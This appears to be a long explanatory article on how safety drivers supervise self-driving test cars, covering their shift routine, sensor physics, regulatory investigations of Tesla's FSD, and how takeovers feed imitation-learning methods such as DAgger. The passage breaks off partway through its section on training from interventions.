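# Vehicle operators in self-driving cars: how people supervise software that is meant to replace them

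## What a vehicle operator does in a self-driving test car

Companies that develop self-driving cars employ vehicle operators to sit in a test car, watch its software drive through ordinary traffic, take control when the software makes a mistake, and record what went wrong. The job has no standard name. British and Californian officials mostly write "safety driver" or "test driver". Vehicle engineers use "in-vehicle fallback test driver", the term in SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, used "trained specialists" when it described its London fleet to The National in March 2026.

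The most similar familiar job is the driving instructor's, a comparison that the 2018 essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* develops. An instructor lets a novice drive in real traffic and presses a second brake pedal when the novice misjudges a gap. But engineers can apply what they learn from one test car to every car in the fleet, whereas a driving lesson improves only one pupil. Supervising a test car also goes on much longer than teaching a teenager, which the essay gives as the main reason it is harder.

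### The system under supervision

The operator supervises an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within stated limits. The task includes steering, braking and responding to other road users, but not choosing where to go and when. Engineers call the limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed the system for. For example, a system's domain might be the streets of a single city in any weather except heavy snow.

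SAE International also maintains the Level 0 to Level 5 scale of driving automation that most regulators use. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it at all times. At Level 4, the system drives without a supervisor inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in.

A prototype's level is the one its engineers aim to reach. In draft rules of January 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) counted a car as a test vehicle if its makers designed it with the goal of reaching Level 3, 4 or 5, and assumed that a human would supervise it continuously in the meantime. A Level 4 test car therefore needs a person watching it, just as a Level 2 family car does, because nobody has yet shown that it can drive without supervision.

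### A shift from start to finish

Each company writes its own procedures. The outline below follows the November 2023 edition of the British Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for automated vehicle trials. The department revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify what it asks of safety drivers, according to the update notes to the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

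Before driving, the operator checks the tyres, lights and brakes, as any professional driver would, and then the sensors, since dirt on a camera lens can matter as much as dirt on a windscreen. The company has to know which software version each car is running because the department wants a record of it. SAE International says a manager should also tell the testers about any update that changes how the car performs. For example, an operator who has learned that the car brakes late for cyclists may find that it brakes early after an update, which drivers behind do not expect.

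On the approved route, the operator engages the system, and a clear signal must show whether the car is in manual or automated mode. British guidance still treats the operator as the driver, who is responsible for the car's safe operation in both modes and may not look at screens unrelated to the journey. The department also asks operators to keep their gaze where a driver's would normally be, so as not to distract other people on the road. Operators keep their hands and feet near the controls. A photograph in the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a man sitting this way in the driver's seat of a moving car, with his hands ready but not driving.

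The operator has to watch both the road and the software. Watching the software means predicting what it is about to do with the car and judging whether that will be good enough, which ordinary drivers never do. A display can help by showing which objects the sensors have picked up, but reading it takes the operator's eyes off the road. Many programmes have therefore put two people in the car, a practice that *Safety Drivers for Robocars* traces to Google and to the teams in the earlier robot races of DARPA, the American defence research agency. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road constantly. The other, the software operator, mostly monitors the software but looks up fairly often, and can cover for a few seconds while the driver shifts in the seat. Having a second person in the car also makes the hours less dull.

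Suppose a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van, and the car does not slow down as the operator expects. The operator brakes, and the system gives up control. A takeover is when a person takes back control from the driving system in this way. Disengagement is a wider term for any end to automated driving during a trip, whether the operator or the system started it. The system may request a takeover with a sound, a light or a vibration, but the operator cannot wait for the request. The department expects operators to be ready to step in "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". It also wants the car to be able to slow down, stop or reach a safer place without help if the operator does not respond to a request.

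Many takeovers are precautionary. An operator who sees a cyclist ahead cannot know whether the software would have braked half a second later, and waiting to find out would endanger the cyclist. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the car would have crashed. California used to require companies to report every deactivation of automated driving, including precautionary ones. Under its new rules, companies must report a deactivation only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation has stopped the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the change was meant to end the overreporting of routine events that had little to do with safety. That seems fair, but the old and new counts are not comparable, and the reports may now omit takeovers based on an operator's well-founded hunch that the car was about to make a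 mistake.

Once the car is safe, the operator or the colleague alongside tags the event by marking the moment in the recording and adding a few words about it. The car has already stored a lot of data. The department recommends logging at least ten times a second, including speed, steering and braking commands, location, driving mode, sensor data on nearby road users, and the time of any intervention. For an incident, it suggests fifty readings a second, from thirty seconds before to fifteen seconds after. The log can show when someone pressed the brake, but only the operator can explain why, for example because they saw a child's feet under a parked van. SAE International asks for accurate and consistent reports of unexpected behaviour because engineers need them to find the root cause.

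At the end of the shift, the operator writes a report and hands over the car and its recordings. The shift should end before the operator is too tired to do the job well, and the department suggests that companies limit the hours per day and the length of any one stint.

### Other people who watch automated cars

The owner of a car with Level 2 driver assistance also supervises software from the driver's seat, and watches it in much the same way. But the owner bought a finished product, probably had no training in supervising it, and doesn't have to report to anyone. SAE International excludes testing of these features from its guidance for test drivers because they already rely on a human to do part of the driving.

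Tesla has put employees called safety monitors in its robotaxis. A monitor often sits in the passenger seat and can stop the car, but may not be able to reach the steering wheel to avoid a cyclist.

A remote assistant works away from the car and gives it advice or instructions, such as which lane to use past a blocked junction, while the car's own software keeps driving. A remote driver controls the car from a distance. The British code allows a safety operator to work from outside the vehicle, as long as they can still resume control. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

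### Why developers test on public roads

Testing unfinished software on public roads needs a justification, because other road users haven't agreed to take part. The Department for Transport wants developers to begin with bench tests and simulation, move to a closed track or private road, and only then test on public roads. It also warns them not to rely on public trials to expose a system to the full range of situations it must handle.

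On public roads, test cars meet situations that nobody thought to stage. Engineers can test hazards on a closed course and vary them thousands of times in a simulator, but both methods start with hazards that someone has imagined. Sensors are also hard to simulate. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* says it is close to impossible to perfectly simulate lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and that simulating radar is almost as hard. That judgement is eight years old, so it should carry somewhat less weight now.

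Driving conditions also differ from place to place, and driving in London is the obvious way to find out whether safety results from American cities apply there. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) records that the committee, elected members who scrutinise the city's transport, remained unconvinced that those results would carry over to London's roads. The committee had also heard about hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres.

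California requires developers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy the vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Developers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

Test cars still pose some risk to other road users, as *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges in its opening lines. It argues that the car and its supervisor together can be about as safe as an ordinary person driving an ordinary car. If so, the public faces the sort of risk it already accepts from pizza deliveries. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the supervisor.

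### When the software learns

Most test cars run the same driving software all day, so they don't learn from a correction when the operator makes it. If the operator takes over because the car mishandles a cyclist in the morning, the car will probably make a similar mistake with a similar cyclist that afternoon. Engineers later select events from the recordings and use them to train a new version of the software or to build simulated tests for it. They then check the result and install it across the fleet.

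The delay is justified because a car that rewrote its own software on the road would be running an untested version, and the department asks for extensive, documented testing of every revision. SAE International allows people to adjust the software during a road test, but only after someone qualified has judged that the change poses no unacceptable risk.

Waymo's cars arrived in London in the autumn of 2025, and for some months people drove them by hand. The company used the data from those drives to train its software in simulation, according to Flash's *Τα ταξί-ρομπότ έφτασαν στην Ευρώπη*, a Greek report that relays Sky News. Around April 2026 it began to let the cars drive themselves, with a person still in the driver's seat. Waymo had hoped to open to the public before the end of 2026, but LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*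 reports that by November the date had slipped to 2027. Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, reported that the London cars still carried a safety driver. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, is testing about 24 cars in the borough of Brent, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*.

Paying passengers can already ride in a supervised car. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began a London service with a licensed minicab driver behind the wheel of each car. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) attributes the driver's presence to law, not technology, because the city licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a driver who stays legally responsible. Britain had opened a separate permit scheme in May that allows services with nobody at the wheel, but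 in early September no company had completed the scheme's first stage in London. Popa is right about the law, but the permit process has not yet tested whether the technology could do without the driver.

### The paradox of the job

Operators help to build their own replacement. When they report a takeover well, developers can use the report to improve the software so that it should need fewer takeovers, and the programme succeeds when the car no longer needs an operator. In London, the operator of a Wayve car belongs to the trade that the car threatens, and Eastern Eye describes protests by drivers' unions outside the offices of Wayve and Waymo. Many other jobs also end when they succeed, though, and this one can move to new cities. Waymo carries passengers without operators in several American cities while it employs operators in London.

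The paradox also affects safety directly, because every improvement gives operators fewer failures to practise on and to stay alert for. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* mentions two rates at which test cars truly needed help: once every 13 miles, reportedly, at Uber, and once every 80,000 miles in a figure that Google's project, now Waymo, once gave. An operator who covers 100 miles in a shift would rescue the car seven or eight times a day at Uber's rate, but only once in 800 shifts, or more than three years of full-time work, at Google's. The two companies drove on different roads and may not have counted in the same way, so the figures show a range rather than a trend. An operator who corrects the car all day knows its habits, while one who waits years for a failure has perhaps a second or two to respond.

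People are bad at waiting to intervene. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its operator had been looking towards her phone. The federal investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), classes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by the person assigned to watch it. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car drives well enough to lull even a professional but not well enough to go unsupervised. If so, a test programme could become more dangerous for a while as its software improves.

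## What human eyes, cameras, radar and lidar measure

A self-driving car and its operator get different information from the same street. The operator relies on eyesight and years of experience with other people, while the car uses cameras, usually radar and often lidar. The car's software turns the sensor signals into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a speed. To predict the software's mistakes, an operator needs some idea of what the sensors measure and what the software has to infer.

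A car at 50 km/h would reach a pedestrian 100 metres ahead in about seven seconds, and a car at 110 km/h in just over three.

### Lidar

The laser pulse that a lidar unit times covers the distance to an object twice, out and back, so the distance is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and t is the time for the round trip. For the pedestrian at 100 metres, the round trip takes about 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The timing has to be very precise, because an error of one nanosecond shifts her position by 15 centimetres.

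Each lidar pulse measures one distance in one direction. By firing in many directions, the unit builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of points on the surfaces around the car. The points get sparser with distance: if neighbouring beams leave the unit 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 0.07 metres apart at 20 metres and about 0.35 metres apart at 100 metres. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would therefore return about 175 points at 20 metres, but only about seven at 100 metres. Seven points are enough to show that something is there and how far away it is, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it is a person or a post.

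Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. But it doesn't measure colour, so it can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Fog, dust and spray scatter the laser light, and a very reflective road sign can distort the point cloud. Waymo (2026) says it redesigned its newest lidar to handle spray and reflective signs, among other problems.

### Radar

Radar also finds distance from the delay of an echo, but it uses radio waves. It can measure speed directly through the Doppler effect, in which waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a higher frequency. The change in frequency is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f is the frequency of the radar and c is the speed of light. At 77 gigahertz, a typical frequency for car radar, an object closing at 10 metres per second raises the frequency of the echo by about 5,100 hertz. A camera has to compare an object's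 position at different moments to estimate its speed.

The Doppler effect only reveals movement towards or away from the radar. A pedestrian who walks straight across the road hardly changes her distance from the car, so her own movement adds almost nothing to the Doppler shift. Yet people who cross in front of the car are among those it most needs to detect.

Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, but they give a blurrier picture. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that angle is about 2.3 degrees, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. A simple radar could therefore detect a stopped lorry without showing which lane it was in. Newer imaging radars combine signals from many small antennas to get a sharper picture.

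### Cameras

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. Of the car's sensors, only the camera can read a traffic light, a road sign or the indicator of the car in front. But it doesn't measure distance directly. A 1.2-metre child at 100 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at about 140 metres. The software has to infer distance from clues such as the usual size of things, the point where a person's feet meet the road, and how the image changes as the car moves.

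Two cameras side by side provide a better clue. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. Engineers call this shift the disparity and measure it in pixels. A small error in the disparity causes an error in depth of about

depth error = Z² × disparity error / (focal length × baseline)

where Z is the distance to the object, the focal length is in pixels and the baseline is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.5 metres and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 0.1 metres at 20 metres. At 100 metres it is 2.5 metres. The distance has grown five times and the error 25 times.

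Errors in depth also cause errors in estimated speed. If two depth estimates half a second apart are each off by 2.5 metres in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Software can reduce the error by averaging over many images, but this takes time, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second.

### The human eye

Human vision is sharp only in a small central region, about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details in this region that are about a sixtieth of a degree apart, or 3 centimetres at 100 metres. That is 12 times finer than the spacing of the lidar beams in the example. Outside this region, people notice movement but little detail. They can look in only one direction at a time, so they build up a picture of the street from a series of glances, while cameras around a car can record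 every direction at once. At night, people see much less colour and detail, and drivers depend on headlights and street lamps.

Eyes also measure long distances badly. They are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so for the same angular error their depth error would be nearly eight times that of the two cameras above. Drivers can still judge distance because they know how big a van is and how roads usually look.

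People are much better at guessing intentions. An operator can often tell that a man chatting to a friend at the kerb doesn't plan to cross, or that a child may follow a ball rolling out between parked cars. The operator has had a lifetime of practice at inferring intentions from posture, movement and setting. The software has to learn to do this because sensors don't measure intentions directly.

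### Detection, classification and prediction

An automated car has to detect that an object is there, classify what it is, and predict where it will go next. It can detect an object and still get the classification or prediction wrong. A classification error often makes the prediction wrong too, because a pedestrian, a bicycle and a plastic bag move in different ways.

The NTSB found that in the Uber crash in Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Better sensors can give the software more time and more detail, but it can still misinterpret what they detect. A Waymo car equipped with lidar and radar has run over a cat, according to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

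### Cameras alone or combined sensors

Developers disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its production cars have no lidar. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Motional combine cameras, radar and lidar.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given several reasons for the camera-only approach. According to DonanımHaber, he predicted in 2019 that companies using lidar would fail, and argued in 2022 that a general solution to driving had to be based on cameras and neural networks, which are software that learns patterns from examples. The reasoning is that roads are built for eyes and people drive using only their eyes, so cameras and good enough software should in principle be sufficient. In 2025, he added that lidar and radar could make a car less safe because their data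 might conflict with that from the cameras.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, agrees that human driving proves eyes can be enough, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He thinks cameras are a sensible choice for a company that wants roughly to match human drivers or to build a product that assists them. But he says the safety of a camera-only car stops improving too early for a service with no driver. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, similarly told TechRadar's reviewer that camera-based rivals quickly reached "90% performance", which wasn't enough without a driver.

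Dolgov gave the example of a Waymo car that got a tree branch caught in its wipers. The branch blocked a camera, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. The example illustrates redundancy well, but it is only one story, and Dolgov, like Musk, has a product to defend.

The argument about conflicting sensors has some merit. If the radar detects a large stationary object ahead while the cameras show an empty road, the object might be a stopped lorry hidden by glare or a metal sign above the road. If the software relies on the radar, the car may brake hard for a sign and get hit from behind. If it relies on the cameras, the car may drive into a lorry. The extra sensor creates this dilemma, but the disagreement also gives a useful warning that one of the sensors is wrong. A camera-only car has no other type of sensor to check against, so it must detect a bad picture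 from the picture itself.

The two companies' hardware reflects these positions. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, which together cover up to 500 metres around the car, according to Waymo (2024). The previous system had 29 cameras and five lidar units, and the electric-vehicle news site Electrek calculates that the total number of sensors has fallen by 42%. The car also has external microphones that help it locate sirens. Waymo's new cameras record 17 megapixels, while Tesla's current cars use 5-megapixel cameras, according to the press report *Waymo’s next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*, which puts the number of Waymo cameras at 16 rather than 13. With the same field of view, a 17-megapixel camera would show a pedestrian in equal detail from about 1.8 times as far away. Waymo uses some of the extra resolution to cover the car's surroundings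 with fewer cameras.

Cameras are cheaper than lidar, though the gap may have narrowed. Tesla has to put its sensors in cars that private buyers pay for, whereas Waymo can spread the price of a lidar unit over years of fares. Waymo says lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years as ordinary car makers have started to use it, and that its sharper cameras cost no more than conventional ones. Its announcement gave no prices, so outsiders can't tell how large the remaining gap is.

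### Fog, glare and darkness

Most of the public evidence on camera-only driving in bad visibility comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 feature for private owners. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer work properly and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works.

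NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had counted nine, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

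NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

Tesla began work on an update to its detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the technique or which cars had it.

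In July 2026, NHTSA requested the missing details in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and whether photon-counting would have helped in each of the crashes. These are the right questions for settling the dispute because they require distances instead of general assurances. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August.

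The letter also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The public can't read it, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian report, points out that the title might be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Much of the other evidence is also hidden. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

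The evidence on darkness is thinner and comes mainly from Musk. Early in 2026, he shared an image reconstructed from photon counts and argued that Tesla's cameras could cope with night and strong glare. Later that year, according to DonanımHaber, he said that detecting objects in low light was one of the main obstacles to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night. He mentioned cats, which are small, often grey, and hard to see against grey tarmac. Lidar would help because it doesn't depend on street lighting or the cat's colour.

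Nine crashes can't show how dangerous FSD is in fog without the number of miles people drove with it in fog and a comparison with human drivers or cars that have lidar. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told investigators that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The findings do suggest that FSD has often failed to detect when its cameras' view was too poor. Better cameras or software might solve that problem, so the case doesn't prove that cameras can never suffice. But a company has to solve it before removing the human supervisor, and Tesla has not published evidence that it has.

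### What the operator cannot see

Fog is hard for people too, but other failures happen in scenes that any driver would find easy. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that had broken traffic laws with FSD switched on, including by running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. Electrek (2026) reports that the investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles and that the number of incidents rose from 58 at the start to 80 by December. NHTSA will assess how accurately FSD detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds appropriately, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Lidar would do little for a car that misread the colour of a light, so this case has less bearing on the argument between Tesla and Waymo.

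It has a lot of bearing on supervision. A person in the driver's seat sees the red light clearly and may assume that the car has registered it too. The first sign to the contrary is that the car doesn't slow down. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes gently would start about 32 metres before the line, while an emergency stop takes about 14 metres. The supervisor therefore has about 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, in which to notice that the expected braking has not begun and to brake hard instead. (These figures assume a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared for gentle braking and 7 for an emergency stop.)

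Many errors give even less warning. If the software mistakes a pedestrian at the kerb for a post, the car will drive past her just as it would if it had identified her correctly and predicted that she would wait. The operator can't tell the two cases apart by watching the road or the car's driving unless the pedestrian steps out. A long stretch of smooth driving is therefore weaker evidence that the software is reliable than it seems, since some of it may have depended on nobody stepping out.

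The car can also detect things the operator can't. A car with lidar may slow down for someone in dark clothing beyond the reach of the headlights. Waymo says its microphones can often pick up a siren and identify its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view. When the car slows for either reason, it seems to the operator to be braking for nothing, and an operator who presses the accelerator would be overruling a correct decision.

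A car's sensors affect how well a human can serve as its backup. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same time, so the supervisor of a camera-only car may be least able to help when the car most needs it. A car with radar is less likely to fail at the same time as its supervisor, but its failures may be harder for the supervisor to anticipate, because human experience is a poor guide to what causes radar errors.

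In its letter, NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to prevent a collision. Tesla may have made the impairment harder to notice in 2024, when it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to justify several public claims, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which would give a driver who believed it little reason to take over in fog.

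### Displays of the car's perception

The obvious remedy is to show the operator what the software has detected. A screen or a projection on the windscreen can outline and label each object and draw its predicted path. Researchers have tested many such displays, mostly for passengers or ordinary drivers.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, colouring the objects that the car had recognised improved people's awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental workload. In another, showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased workload. The added workload is a drawback for test operators, because those predictions are among the things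 they most need to check.

Colley and colleagues also ran a new three-day online study with 74 people. On the first day, most participants rated a series of displays or designed their own, while an algorithm used some of the ratings to adjust settings such as the size and transparency of the markings. Where the algorithm kept adjusting the display on the following days, participants gave better ratings for trust, predictability, perceived safety and workload. But these ratings of how people felt don't show whether anyone would have noticed a missing pedestrian sooner, and the survey mentions no trial with professional operators.

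Petersen, Robert and Yang (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, gave some drivers no information, some a status update, and some an update with a suggested action. Greater awareness of the situation was associated with more trust in the car and better performance on a second task unrelated to driving. That is useful for someone who wants to answer emails on the way to work, but higher trust could be a bad result for a test operator, who has no second task and is supposed to remain suspicious of the car.

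Displays of uncertainty look more promising for this job. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which abstract bars showed how uncertain the system was. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less and took control sooner. But in an experiment by Beller and colleagues, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both trust and awareness, so the effect seems to depend on the design.

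Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues distinguish between showing whether the system is confident that it can handle a situation and showing what in the scene might exceed its limits. The first kind of display will be wrong whenever the software is confident but mistaken. In the Tesla crashes where the car failed to detect that glare or dust had impaired its cameras, such a display could have shown high confidence until the moment of impact.

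A picture of the detected objects is more useful in that case, because an operator can compare it with the street and notice that a lorry ahead is missing from the screen. But a driver who looks at a screen for two seconds at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without watching the road, so the second member of a two-person crew is better placed to make the comparison.

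## How supervised driving becomes training data

When an operator takes over, engineers get an example of a situation that the software may have handled badly and of what a person did instead. Most of the work of using that example to improve the software happens after the operator's shift ends.

### One takeover, from the street to the next release

*Online to Offline* (2020), by the American self-driving vehicle developer Aurora, follows a single takeover through the company's process. A vehicle ahead of the test car turned and then suddenly pulled into a parking space. The software should have steered slightly to one side and passed the vehicle, but it hesitated. The operators took over, drove around the parking vehicle to avoid holding up traffic, and tagged the event.

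Aurora's reviewers watched the recording, confirmed that the software had failed to pass smoothly, and made a first diagnosis. The diagnosis matters because the same hesitation can have different causes. The software might have misjudged the vehicle's position, wrongly predicted that it would pull out again, or predicted correctly but planned too cautiously. Examples of confident passing would help only with the last problem.

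Engineers then rebuilt the scene in simulation and varied details such as the speed of the parking vehicle, creating 50 new simulations from that one takeover. They adjusted the software and ran it through the new simulations and the existing tests, including regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Then they tried it on the road again. Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020) adds that the company reran the same tests whenever it changed the code and could turn most takeovers into tests within days.

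Waymo has since automated much of this work. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an evaluation program, the Critic, that searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the software on them and tests the new version in simulation. Labelling is also automatic, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). People still help decide whether a version is ready for the road, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes roles for a steering committee and a safety board in that decision.

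### Training data and test data

A takeover can provide material for perception, prediction or planning, but each task needs a different kind of example.

| Task | What engineers train the software on | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: finding and identifying objects | Sensor recordings in which people or labelling programs have marked the objects | Compare its output with trusted labels on other recordings |
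| Prediction: estimating where others will go | Recorded scenes, paired with what each road user did next | Compare predicted and actual movements in other scenes |
| Planning: choosing a path and speed | Paths and speeds that human drivers chose, including after takeovers | Let it drive in simulation, or compare its plan with what a trained driver did |

Examples for prediction are the easiest to get, because the recording shows what a cyclist did a few seconds later. Perception labels take more work. Aurora's early software could mistake another vehicle's exhaust fumes for an obstacle and brake for them. To correct that, engineers needed correctly labeled recordings of exhaust, because an example of an operator driving through the fumes would not have taught the software what they were.

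Engineers have to keep the recordings they train on apart from the ones they test on. Otherwise a good score may only show that the software has learned those particular recordings. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, faced this problem when they estimated what Waymo's cars would have done if operators had not taken over in 2019. They ran the 2019 software instead of the newer version available to them, because lessons from those takeovers had already improved the newer one.

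Waymo also tests later versions of its software against a library of past takeovers. This is sensible, but passing a familiar scenario mainly shows that a known fault has not come back. It is weaker evidence that the software is free of faults nobody has found yet.

### Imitation learning and compounding errors

In imitation learning, engineers train a system to choose the actions that a human demonstrator chose in similar situations. They record each situation s and the driver's action a, such as a steering angle. They then adjust the software's policy π, the rule that turns situations into actions, to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

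‖π(s) − a‖²

*DTCCL* (2025), a study of planning software for autonomous buses, starts from the squared difference between the software's action and the human's. It treats takeovers as especially valuable examples because the human did something the software would not have done.

Software that copies human drivers works well in situations that resemble the recordings it learned from. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. If the software steers slightly too far to the right, the car drifts closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers ever went. The software has no example of steering back from there, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong and may take the car into a situation even less like the recordings.

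In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. In a simulator, SimLingo came close to collisions much more often than the expert did in the training data. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard mathematical account. A drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the software chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert meets. For plain copying,

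J(software) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

One factor of T comes from the software having T opportunities to make its first mistake. The other comes from what can follow, since the car may then be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive, where the software may keep choosing badly and make up to T mistakes.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the expected extra cost would be about εT, or 0.1, if mistakes did not compound. The bound for plain copying is εT², or 100, a thousand times higher. This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues point out that some problems show this quadratic growth, but a car that usually recovers from a small drift will do much better.

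Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train the software on the expert's own drives. Then they let the software drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what they would have done in each one. They add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the software and repeat. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a car-racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* Under their assumptions, the best policy from these rounds satisfies

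J(software) ≤ J(expert) + uεT + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If u = 1, the middle term is 0.1. If recovering from a mistake can cost ten units, it is 1. And if a mistake can ruin the whole drive, u can be as large as T, which brings the figure back to 100. DAgger therefore helps most where an expert could still rescue the car.

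The ε in the bound measures disagreement in the situations that the software reaches, which may be harder than those the expert reaches, so the same model may not achieve 0.0001 there. The expert also has to label those situations, and the number of training rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The simple form above assumes unlimited data in each round. Its added constant does not shrink with ε, so 0.1 indicates how the cost grows but does not guarantee the total.

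### Training on interventions

The original DAgger is awkward on a public road, because the expert would have to keep saying what to do while the software drove, even towards a pedestrian. In HG-DAgger, a variant that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person takes control when they think it necessary, much as a vehicle operator already does, and engineers train the software on the correction.

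The drawback is that the recording includes the expert's actions only from the takeover onward. It doesn't show what the expert would have done in the seconds before, when the software was making its mistake. The DAgger bound does not automatically cover such data.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used data from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each car saved the 30 seconds before and after a takeover, and the researchers kept 11,162 of these segments. They shifted the human corrections 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and added variations on the software's own plans. A second model then scored these alternatives. Where one scored clearly higher than what the car had done in the six seconds before a takeover, the researchers used it as the new training target.

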